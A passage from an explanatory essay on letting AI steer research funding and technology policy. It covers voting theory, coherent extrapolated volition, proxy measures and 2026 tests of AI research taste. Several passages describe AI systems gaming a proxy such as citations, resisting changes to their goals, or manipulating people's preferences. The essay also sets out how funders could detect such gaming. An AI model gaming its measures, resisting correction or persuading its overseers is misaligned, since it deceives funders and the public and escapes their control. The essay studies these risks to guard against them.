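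This is a good argument for faster decisions, but putting an AI in charge is only one way to get them. A regulator can shorten its notice period. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest slowing the acceleration itself, for example by requiring tests before companies release new AI systems.

They also reject the idea that people can solve alignment and leave every other problem to the superintelligence. Some dangers will arrive before it does, such as a small group using less capable AI to seize a government. Some opportunities will also close early. The United States and China could agree now that whichever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits, because neither knows who that will be. Once one of them has developed it, that country will have much less reason to agree.

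On some questions, though, they think it makes sense to leave the work to later AI. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a funder gains little by spending heavily today on searching for drug candidates by hand. It could reasonably spend its money now on things that will take years whatever AI can do, such as training people or negotiating a treaty.

### Agreements between rivals

Sometimes everyone involved would prefer to develop technologies in a safer order, but nobody is willing to act alone. Two countries might each stop a dangerous weapons programme if they could be sure the other had stopped too. MacAskill and Moorhouse think all major countries would probably prefer that no one develop biological weapons, but an agreement not to develop them is very hard to verify and enforce.

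AI could help rivals reach an agreement. Negotiators often hide how much they would concede, because revealing it weakens their position. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each side could send an AI delegate with access to its secrets. The delegates would negotiate, report only the deal and forget everything else. Suppose two makers of desktop DNA machines would each delay their launch to add better screening if the other did too. One would accept a delay of up to nine months and the other up to six. The delegates could settle on five months without either company revealing its limit.

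AI could then help check that both sides kept to the treaty. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak sensitive information. A human inspector who visits a laboratory learns things unrelated to the treaty and may pass them on. Developers could build an AI inspector that reported only whether it had found a violation.

If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, the world needs much more capacity for prevention and global government than it has, so this kind of help could be vital. AI monitoring might provide some of that capacity without anyone looking through people's private information. But Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe what these tools might do and don't report trials in which rivals have relied on them. They also list serious dangers. Small groups could use coordination tools to take power and keep it. Tools that make promises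 binding would also make threats binding, which could start a race to extort. Humanity could also commit itself permanently to choices it later regretted.

### The record of human steering

The remaining argument starts from how people steer technology now. Nielsen thinks markets handle safety very well when a product's dangers are immediate and obvious to its customers. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, crashed three times in its first year and never really recovered. Other makers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. Markets do badly when harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across many people. With CFCs, buyers got safer refrigerators but did not pay for the damage to the ozone layer. Leaded petrol, asbestos and the pesticide DDT also came into use with little resistance.

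People have become better at steering technology since then. Nielsen points out that new technologies have faced much tougher regulation since about 1970, and suggests that this may be one reason economic growth slowed. A supporter of AI steering could answer that the improvement was clumsy if regulation made people safer by slowing harmless and dangerous inventions alike. An AI with better judgement might slow only the dangerous ones.

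King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, makes a different complaint, that science produces too little. King helped create Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments itself and made new discoveries. He argues that scientific productivity must increase greatly to address climate change, food insecurity, antibiotic resistance, cancer and future pandemics, and that AI is the "only feasible way" to achieve this.

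His reasons concern the limits of human minds. Research databases now hold hundreds of millions of records, and no scientist can read more than a tiny fraction of the work that matters to them. In 1986 Don Swanson connected two separate bodies of research and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The evidence was already in print, but no published paper had put it together. Scientists also learn from similar textbooks and may share the same blind spots. And some subjects are too big for one mind. Even a yeast cell has thousands of interacting genes, proteins and other molecules, more than anyone can keep track of.

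This is a strong argument for letting AI do research, but concluding that AI should steer research takes another step. King supplies it by considering what happens once AI can produce hypotheses in enormous numbers. A million software agents would not have a million laboratories, so somebody would have to decide which hypotheses to test. Spending ten minutes on each of a million hypotheses would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. King therefore proposes "virtual research councils", AI systems that would divide computing power, laboratory time and samples among competing research programmes. They would weigh the likely gain in knowledge against cost and safety, and set aside resources for speculative work, for repeating experiments and for neglected problems.

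King's claim that AI is the only feasible way goes beyond his evidence. He doesn't compare AI with reforms of human science, some of which look promising, such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's long grants to selected scientists. Such reforms might still be far too small for the problems on his list. But a poor human record shows only that there is room for improvement, and an AI would have to prove that it could do better.

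### Advice or authority

Most people who make this case do not ask for an AI that decides alone. Good wrote of an AI making suggestions. King wants his virtual councils to work within objectives that people have authorised, and says AI should inform, but not make, political decisions about the goals of science. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly propose ways to give human decision-makers better advice. Bostrom's 2003 paper comes closest to proposing a general handover of decisions to AI.

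An AI adviser can provide all the benefits of better foresight if people follow its good advice, but they may not. King cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people and AI worked together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When that was the AI, adding people often made the results worse. In the example of the two vaccine projects, suppose the board overrules the AI in a random quarter of cases and then chooses with its usual skill. The chance of picking the better project falls from 80% to 75%, which means 400 more deaths on average.

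A board that overruled the AI only when it knew something the AI did not could do better than either would alone. So the case for removing the board's veto depends on whether its members can tell when to use it. The experiments suggest that people often can't, at least on tasks where researchers can score the answers. They are weaker evidence about choices that depend on values, such as how much to spend on a rare disease, where there may be no correct answer to score.

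Speed is a better reason to give an AI authority, but only over decisions that can't wait. During an outbreak, an AI might need to block a suspicious DNA order within seconds. People could write the rules beforehand and review the decision the next day, and a mistaken block would usually do little more than delay a laboratory's work. Funding for batteries or vaccines, by contrast, takes years to produce results, so a few weeks of human discussion about which to fund will rarely be what holds the technology up, even if other parts of research are moving much faster.

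Rivals can use AI to draft and check an agreement while people keep the power to sign it. Enforcement is harder to leave to people, because if either government can switch off an inspector, the other has little reason to rely on it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some parts of a treaty. These systems would have real authority, but only over terms that people had already accepted.

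Whether people's poor record of steering technology justifies giving an AI authority depends on why they steered it badly. When chemists introduced CFCs, nobody knew about the threat to the ozone layer, and a better-informed adviser might have been enough. Other failures come from decision-makers' own interests. Officials can already consult impartial experts, but MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology. They could also ignore a superintelligent adviser, whereas an AI with the power to decide would be harder to ignore. But the same officials would probably choose that AI and write its instructions, and they could make it serve the interests that had led them to ignore good advice.

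## Deciding what the AI should aim for

Whoever writes a steering AI's instructions has to tell it what counts as a good result. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates choosing this aim from finding out what people want and what their actions will lead to, and from keeping up when the aim changes. A superintelligence could help a great deal with finding out what people want and predicting what their actions will lead to, but someone would still have to choose the aim, even if every forecast came true.

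### Perfect forecasts and a reversed ranking

The public fund divides $100 million a year among a vaccine platform, battery storage and desktop DNA synthesis. Suppose an AI forecasts the effects of each one perfectly, and the board scores the forecast effects on health, income and safety. Zero means no change, and a negative score means harm. DNA synthesis gets -8 for safety because malicious users could avoid the checks that specialist companies make. The board then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

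| Technology | Health | Income | Safety | Total with weights 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine platform | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Battery storage | 1 | 9 | 0 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Desktop DNA synthesis | 6 | 7 | -8 | 5.1 | 0.6 |

With weights of 0.4 for health, 0.5 for income and 0.1 for safety, DNA synthesis ranks first, with a score of 0.4 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 - 0.1 × 8 = 5.1. If the board moves 0.3 of the weight from income to safety and the forecasts stay the same, the order reverses, with vaccines first and DNA synthesis last.

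A much smaller change in the weights can change which technology ranks first. If health stays at 0.4, vaccines overtake DNA synthesis once the weight on safety passes about 0.12. Two board members who gave safety 0.10 and 0.13 would probably think they agreed, but would back different technologies. An AI that only informs could be very useful here, because it could tell the board exactly at what weight the ranking changes.

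The scores contain value judgements too. To put lives and income on one scale, someone had to decide how many lives are worth as much as a given rise in income. Adding the scores also lets a large enough gain in income make up for any amount of danger. A board that rejected this could set a limit, such as refusing anything that scores below -5 for safety, which would rule out DNA synthesis under either set of weights. Even a perfect forecast of an epidemic may only be a probability, so the board would also have to decide whether a small chance of disaster should count for more than the harm multiplied by its probability.

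### Weights from a legislature

The most familiar way to set the aim is for a legislature to fix the weight of each goal by law when it passes the research budget. England's health service does something similar. NICE, the body that advises it on new treatments, compares the cost of each extra year of healthy life with a published threshold. Anyone can criticize a published number, and voters can remove the politicians who defend it. It is also easy to check that the AI has used the legislated weights, because anyone who has the scores can redo the sum.

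An AI may disregard any value the legislature leaves out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a superintelligence should be for, Yudkowsky (2004) argues against giving an AI a short list of principles. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and an AI that pursued only ten of them would disregard the rest. It might protect people from harm by restricting their liberty. The fund's three scores don't cover privacy or the treatment of laboratory animals. An AI might approve a cruel or intrusive grant that human officials working to the same weights would probably hesitate over, because the officials care about such things themselves.

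Yudkowsky also complains that people who propose such lists make no plans in case the lists are wrong. An AI that can rewrite itself and is trying to maximise a fixed goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. This is a serious objection to giving permanent weights to a superintelligence with wide powers, but a much weaker one to using an AI to rank grant applications under weights that expire every year.

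Legislators may also not want to publish the weights, because voters could see from the weight on safety how much danger their representatives would accept in return for money. A law requiring "a balance of health, prosperity and safety" is easier to pass, but then the AI, or the company that trained it, has to choose the weights.

### Adding up preferences

An AI could instead collect and combine everybody's preferences. It could question millions of people in far more depth than a pollster can, including people whom legislators tend to ignore. But even if it knew exactly what people want, there may be no majority choice. Suppose the public consists of three equal groups who accept all the scores above and differ only in how they weight them.

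| Group | Weights for health, income, safety | Vaccines | Batteries | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Growth | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| Cures | 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 | 5.15 | 4.55 | 5.75 |

The Cautious and Cures groups prefer vaccines to batteries. The Cautious and Growth groups prefer batteries to DNA synthesis. The Growth and Cures groups prefer DNA synthesis to vaccines. So whichever technology the fund picks, there is another that two-thirds of the public prefer.

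The result then depends on the order of the votes. If the public first chooses between vaccines and batteries, vaccines win, then lose to DNA synthesis. If it first chooses between batteries and DNA synthesis, batteries win, then lose to vaccines. Anyone who knows the rankings and sets the order of the votes can get any of the three results, and an AI that had collected the rankings would know them.

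The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, and he set three modest conditions for them. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's order of any two options should depend only on how individuals order those two. No single person's preferences should always prevail. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all three conditions. Because this is a logical impossibility, a superintelligence could not find one either.

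No rule works for every possible set of rankings, but many actual sets cause no trouble. If the Cures group ranked batteries second instead of last, batteries would beat each of the other technologies by two to one. So the theorem doesn't imply, as people sometimes think, that democracy is incoherent or that a group might as well have a dictator.

The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings, so counting how strongly people feel avoids it. If the AI averages the three groups' totals, batteries win with 4.68, ahead of vaccines with 4.55 and DNA synthesis with 3.92. Averaging works only if a point means the same to each group, which is hard to establish. It also rewards exaggeration. If the Cautious group claimed to give income no weight and safety a weight of 0.8, the average for batteries would fall to about 4.0 and vaccines would win. A superintelligence that could tell what people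 really wanted would remove the reward for lying, but someone would still have to decide whether a fanatic's strong feelings should count for more than a moderate's mild ones.

Adding up preferences may therefore only move the value choices somewhere else. Baum and Slavkovik make this argument, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* repeats it. Someone has to choose the rule for adding up preferences and decide whether to count children, foreigners, or people not yet born who will live with cheap DNA synthesis. These choices attract less attention than a vote on the budget, but they can decide the vote's outcome.

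Preferences may also be the wrong thing to add up. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI developers for using people's preferences as a substitute for their values, and for treating those preferences as uniform and unchanging. Someone enthusiastic about desktop DNA machines might change their mind after talking to a virologist. Talking to an AI could also change people's minds, but for worse reasons. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could argue almost anyone into almost any position. If the fund judged its AI by how closely spending matched public preferences, such an AI could do well by changing the preferences instead of the spending. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only when the person had their own qualified AI adviser.

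### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's own proposal tries to deal with mistaken preferences. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity and accounts for more than missing facts. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. If those wishes were too uncertain or contradictory to predict, it would stop and call a programmer.

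CEV is not a majority vote, because the strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it. A weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For the fund, this would mean that a well-founded fear of desktop DNA synthesis could block a grant even if equally widespread enthusiasm would not be enough to secure one. (Before finishing the essay he decided that such rules should perhaps not be part of the AI's starting design, in case they made the design too hard to improve.)

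CEV is attractive because it gives no one's present opinions priority, including those of the programmers. It also leaves room for moral progress. An AI that served the preferences of American voters in 1800 would have upheld slavery, and people today may be making mistakes that their descendants will find just as appalling. Fixed weights or a tally of current opinion would preserve any such mistakes.

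Its great weakness is that nobody could check the answer. A board can compare a forecast of battery prices with the actual prices, but it can't observe what humanity would want after fifty more years of thought. Yudkowsky himself warns people not to use this kind of reasoning on one another. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real wishes. He thinks a superintelligence calls for different precautions. But the fund's AI would work for politicians, and they could defend any unpopular grant as the one the public would want if it understood the issue.

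People's extrapolated wishes might also conflict. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should support human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. If people partly form their values by deliberating with one another, the AI may have no answer to discover beforehand. Nearly everyone might agree, after reflection, that humanity should survive, but still disagree about whether to prioritise batteries or vaccines. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects more broadly that CEV prioritises an idealised state that nobody can know in practice over the preferences people actually express.

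Agreement might turn out badly too. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80% of people proved selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the AI, because that would impose the programmers' morality on everyone. He instead considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could only approve or refuse it. This would give the excluded 20% some protection, but not much, because it would depend on one person's decision.

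A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, proposes CEV only for people who are "extremely confident" that they can align an advanced AI on complicated targets. No developer can reasonably claim that confidence in 2026, but a modest version of the idea is usable now. An AI could tell a board member that batteries will become cheap without the fund's money, predict that she would then prefer to fund vaccines, and test the prediction by asking her. Yudkowsky calls this a short-distance extrapolation, meaning one that the person would readily accept once somebody explained it.

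*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also looks for something people can use sooner than CEV, which it argues requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation first. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. People can already check accuracy and competence against outside facts. The standard would forbid an AI from deceiving the board even if the AI concluded that humanity, on reflection, would approve of the deception. It would not help the board choose between vaccines and batteries, which is not its purpose.

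### Criteria that people with different values might share

Without choosing a moral theory or a voting rule, Bostrom and colleagues ask how the approach of superintelligence should change what people want from policy, whatever they wanted before. For example, someone who cares a lot about equality and someone who cares only a little might both have reason to care somewhat more. Bostrom and colleagues propose directions of change that apply from many different starting points, and group them under four headings.

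| Heading | What the criteria ask for | A possible use by the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Rapid progress, safe AI, the ability to prevent global catastrophe, and little disruption | Pay for DNA screening before cheaper DNA machines |
| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone exposed to the risks, some resources for less popular values, and no needless upheaval in wealth and power | Make vaccines affordable in countries that had no say |
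| Population | Protection for digital minds that can suffer, and coordinated decisions about creating new beings | Little bearing on these three technologies |
| Process | Wisdom, technical understanding, speed, and a willingness to adapt old rules | Appoint a board that can follow the AI's reasoning |

Allocation criteria add the most to a table of weighted scores. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk if someone built a superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits. The same argument applies to desktop DNA synthesis, since an engineered virus would not stay in the country that had paid for the machines. Total income doesn't measure this kind of fairness, because it is the same whether the gains go to the people at risk or to somebody else.

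They also argue that in a very rich world it matters most that less popular values don't end up with nothing. If the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. A society that cared only slightly about poverty could then end it at little cost, but one that didn't care at all would not do so. On a much smaller scale, the fund could set aside $1 million of its $100 million for diseases so rare that they would never be funded on a weighted total.

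The criteria can't replace weights, because they indicate which way policy should move but not how far. They also conflict. Preventing a catastrophe might require intensive global surveillance, but Bostrom and colleagues also want individuals to keep a decent degree of control over their own lives. They wrote with the arrival of superintelligence in mind, but they consider the criteria relevant to research funders as well as governments, and they don't claim the list is complete. A board would get the most from the list by using it to check what its own scores had left out.

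### How a proxy goes wrong

Once people agree on an aim, the AI still needs something to measure. Better health may take twenty years to show up, so a funder uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as citations, patents or the level of antibodies in a volunteer's blood. A proxy works as long as the easiest way to raise it is to do what the funder wants, but a sufficiently capable AI may find easier ways to raise it without achieving that aim.

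Suppose a fund supports ten research teams. A team doing ordinary research produces one useful result and 10 citations a year, while a team writing fashionable review articles produces no useful results and 30 citations. Under human managers, one team drifts into writing reviews, and the fund gets nine useful results and 120 citations. An AI told to maximise citations would switch all ten teams to reviews, which would raise citations to 300 and end the useful results. The AI would have followed its instructions, and greater intelligence would only have helped it find this strategy sooner.

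Yudkowsky gives an extreme version, in which developers train an AI to make people smile and it fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies the problem with a mathematical model and finds that catastrophic outcomes remain possible even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees of alignment. One illustration plots the number of meals a kitchen prepares against customer satisfaction. A badly run kitchen can improve both at once, so judging the cook by the number of meals seems sensible. But once the kitchen is working at its limit, serving more meals means serving worse ones. A proxy can therefore have an excellent record until someone pursues it as far as possible, and a superintelligence would be good at doing that.

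Mathematicians say this has begun to happen to them. On 11 September 2026, days after AI solved one of the field's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, issued a statement titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao, one of the 25, published it on his blog. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that AI companies are using famous problems as a benchmark when solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

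The medallists describe how the proxy used to work. Every known method had failed on a famous problem, so a solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. People who tried and failed to solve the problem also learned a lot. AI can now produce the solution without the years of human work that used to come before and after it. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground". This failure is harder to see than mathematical errors because the answers may all be correct.

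Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agreed with much of the statement but not with how it ranked understanding and solving problems. Some mathematicians mainly want to understand, and solve problems as a means to that. Others, including Gowers, lean towards wanting to solve problems, and value understanding largely because it helps them do so. An AI that produced only solutions would therefore serve some mathematicians much worse than others. If experts in one field disagree about which is the goal and which is the proxy, a legislature is unlikely to get it right for all of science.

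People also chose these proxies long before AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan points out that universities have always rewarded producing papers and that departments count citations. The economist Joshua Gans notes in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that mathematicians themselves put the million-dollar prizes on the Millennium problems. An AI trained on such institutions' past decisions would learn to pursue what they rewarded.

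How much lost understanding matters depends on what a funder is paying for. A patient wants a drug that works, whether or not anyone can explain it. The Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen, writing in the same pair of responses, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. But people need to understand a drug or a battery to know when it might fail and to think of the next one. A technology fund that judged its success only by finished products could erode the knowledge that future products depend on.

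### How a funder would notice

The basic way to check a proxy is to keep a second measure that plays no part in the AI's instructions or rewards, and to watch whether the two diverge. A vaccine fund that selects projects by antibody levels can follow some volunteers for long enough to see who falls ill. A mathematics fund that counts solved problems can ask people who had no part in a proof to explain its method six months later and use it on a different problem. If the number of solved problems doubles but hardly anyone can do this, the count is no longer a good proxy for understanding.

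A research fund could ask outside scientists to judge a random sample of its projects each year without telling them how the AI had scored each one. It would need to start before the AI began selecting projects, to have a baseline for comparison. Suppose that in the last year of human selection the scientists found 12 of 20 projects useful, and the average project earned 40 citations. Three years later the average is 90 citations, but the scientists find only 5 of 20 useful. Samples this small can vary a good deal by chance, so the fund should look at more projects before it concludes that the AI is at fault. It should check the highest-scoring projects with extra care, because gaming of the measure is most likely to show up there.

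The second measure stays informative only while nobody is trying to raise it. If the fund starts rewarding the AI for good reviews, the reviews become another proxy, and the AI may learn to pick projects that impress reviewers. A superintelligence might guess what the reviewers look for without being told. Changing the reviewers and their questions each year would make that harder. The board should also decide in advance how large a gap would make it suspend the AI, because it will be reluctant to find anything wrong when citations have just doubled.

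Some losses will be slow to appear in any measure. The medallists write that a mathematical idea can take decades or even centuries to become a tool that everyone uses, so a fund can't wait to see which tools are missing. It would have to look for earlier signs, such as fewer students entering a field, or seminars where nobody can answer questions about the proof.

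## Testing whether an AI picks good research directions

Once a fund has chosen its aim and a way to measure progress, it still needs to know whether an AI can pick projects that will achieve that aim. This takes research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. Researchers published several tests of this ability in 2026. In tests that allow a comparison with experienced researchers, AI has usually done worse. But researchers disagree a great deal with one another, so it isn't obvious how high a good judge should score.

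### Why taste is hard to test

An AI company can give a model millions of mathematics and programming problems, check its answers and train it on the results, which helps explain why AI has improved so quickly in both fields. Nobody can check a research direction that way. A funder that backs a new kind of battery may wait ten years to find out whether it works, and one result is weak evidence of whether the choice was good, because good projects can fail through bad luck. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a promising vaccine abandoned because of unexpected side effects.

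Tests of research taste need a stand-in for the right answer. Most compare the AI's choices with what researchers did next, what experts prefer, or how experiments turned out. Any of these can mislead. In the 1990s the biochemist Katalin Karikó repeatedly failed to win grants for research on messenger RNA, which later made some of the first Covid vaccines possible and won her a share of a Nobel Prize. If an AI had recommended funding her at the time, a test based on expert opinion would have counted the recommendation as a mistake.

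Citations are another possible proxy for research taste. *TastyBench* tested whether leading models could predict, from summaries of papers, which ones would collect citations fastest. The models did poorly, but the paper also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of taste.

### What researchers did next

The largest test, in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compares AI research proposals with the papers that people went on to publish. The researchers collected the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. AI agents running on six models searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

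Zhong and colleagues measured whether the AI proposals drew on the same earlier papers as the human work and whether they contained the same ideas. A separate language model judged the overlap in ideas by comparing the problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Because human researchers' ideas also differ, the team scored the 2026 papers against one another and used the result as the human level. On average, the AI proposals reached about 26% of that level for citations and 18% for ideas. No group of proposals reached half of it on either measure, and making the groups up to 17 times larger helped only a little.

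The agents found the same problems as people much more often than the same solutions. For example, some large AI models waste time loading parts of themselves into memory. In one paper, researchers retrained the component that chooses which parts to use, so that it favoured parts already loaded. An agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and trying to predict which parts it would need next. The automatic judge counted this as a mismatch, although either approach might work.

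A low match might mean that the AI had poor taste, or that it had good ideas nobody had tried. To find out, eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 of the human papers without being told which was which.

| Average rating, out of 100 | Human papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
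| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 |

The AI proposals read almost as well as the papers, but the reviewers were much less confident that they would work. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest for expected success, at 46.6, compared with 54.2 for those that matched one. This suggests most of the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities.

Two things may have made the AI look worse than it was. The reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so the review was only partly blind, and reviewers who distrust AI could have marked those proposals down. The papers also had an advantage, because ideas that fail early seldom become papers.

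The ratings also show that matching human ideas is a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas and got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and got the highest, 46.9, which was close to the average for the human papers.

In a smaller test, *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) paired each of the next steps proposed in 19 recent machine learning papers with a plausible one from a similar paper. Eight language models then chose between the two options in each of the 80 pairs. Because language models often favour whichever option comes first, a model counted as agreeing with a paper's authors only if it chose their suggestion in both orders. The models agreed on between 45% and 67.5% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

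In a small pilot, people chose the authors' suggestion 61% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have given 50%, and the two results can't be compared directly. Trehan and Chopra are right not to treat the authors' suggestion as the correct answer, because a laboratory may plan its next project around the equipment it already owns, and a funder with no such limits might reasonably prefer the other option.

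### What experts prefer

Experts can judge a proposal even if no one has pursued it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a test based on the opinions of experienced researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI. The researchers separately scored proposals written by an AI, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

Before these discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some researchers had misread a proposal, while others disagreed about whether a technique would work. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. The final test keeps 92 pairs in which the two scores also differed by at least two points out of five, and Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on those pairs at 77%.

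The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance, although they were among the best models at general tasks.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even 60% might be luck. The human figure comes from pairs on which researchers had firm opinions, and people would do worse on a typical set of proposals. Fable 5 also reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. Funders usually compare proposals on different questions, so the 69% figure may be more relevant to them.

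In a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the unsolved puzzle from each of many recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. They had 26 models propose hypotheses about each puzzle and sent a selection to the scientists who wrote the papers. More than 5,000 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue each idea.

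Bao and colleagues then had three AI judges rate the same hypotheses. The correlation between the AI ratings and the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, but the AI judges scored nearly everything somewhat above the middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use the whole scale made little difference. Two of the judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, by 6.67 to 4.36 out of 9 in one case.

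Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 leading models could recognise unsound methods in 1,099 real research proposals before anyone spent money on them. These models were also strongly biased towards approval. The low correlations mean that the ranking is unreliable as well, so a funder couldn't make up for the generous scores by choosing the proposals at the top of the list.

The models also rarely proposed that an expected effect might not exist. Human authors proposed such a hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. In more than 90% of the cases where the human authors proposed one, no model did. This gap matters for a medical funder because finding out that a common treatment does nothing can be as valuable as finding a new one.

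Training can bring an AI closer to expert opinion. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. It correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a biologist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for the probability of being true. They compare this with reviewers at academic conferences, who agree about which of two papers is better 61% of the time. This comparison doesn't show that the model judges better than a reviewer, because the reviewers were assessing whole papers rather than short hypotheses.

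An AI trained this way also learns the scientists' preferences. Their willingness to pursue an idea depended more than twice as much on whether it was probably true as on whether it was new, and they preferred ideas that resembled their own work. A model trained to match their judgments would be little help to a funder that wanted more daring research.

### How experiments turn out

Experts can also misjudge research ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) cites a study by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI's advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out. Kanke therefore had every proposed experiment run, including those the AI judged least worthwhile.

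Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each read seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, the model proposed five small experiments, estimated the probability that each would reach a threshold the model had set in advance, and ranked them. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several copies. Separate AI agents ran the experiments, which took only minutes of computing, and three AI auditors assessed the results. Of 415 experiments, 194 were judged sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those were also judged to go beyond the original paper in a way most researchers would not have thought of.

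The models were better at proposing experiments than at choosing among them. A model's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick from five. But taking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. Models tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank their proposals in roughly the order they had written them, which takes very little judgement.

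The models' forecasts were moderately good. Kanke scored them by averaging the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment reached its threshold, 0 if it didn't). Perfect forecasts would score 0, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. The models scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have got by using the success rate of experiments on the other papers. However, a fresh copy of the same model that read only the paper and the experiment descriptions forecast about as well as the model that had designed the experiments.

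The main weakness of this test is that AI did all the judging, without any human researchers. The auditors also tended to prefer obvious experiments, so a model that shared their preference would appear to have good taste. On the other hand, the models were close to the best available, and the larger ones did much better. Four larger models produced about three sound, valuable and new experiments out of five, compared with about one for two smaller models.

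A model working alone designed and ran the five experiments for about $15. At that price, a funder hardly needs to choose well among ideas, because it can test them all and keep what works. Choosing well matters far more when testing one idea requires a clinical trial that costs tens of millions of dollars.

Another way to use real outcomes is to have an AI predict which of two known methods did better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public tables of test results, nearly all for language tasks. They removed the results from the descriptions and trained a small model to pick the winner. The model had to pick the winner whichever method was listed first, so guessing would score 25%. It scored 20% before training and 77.1% after, compared with 61.1%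 for the much larger GPT-5.

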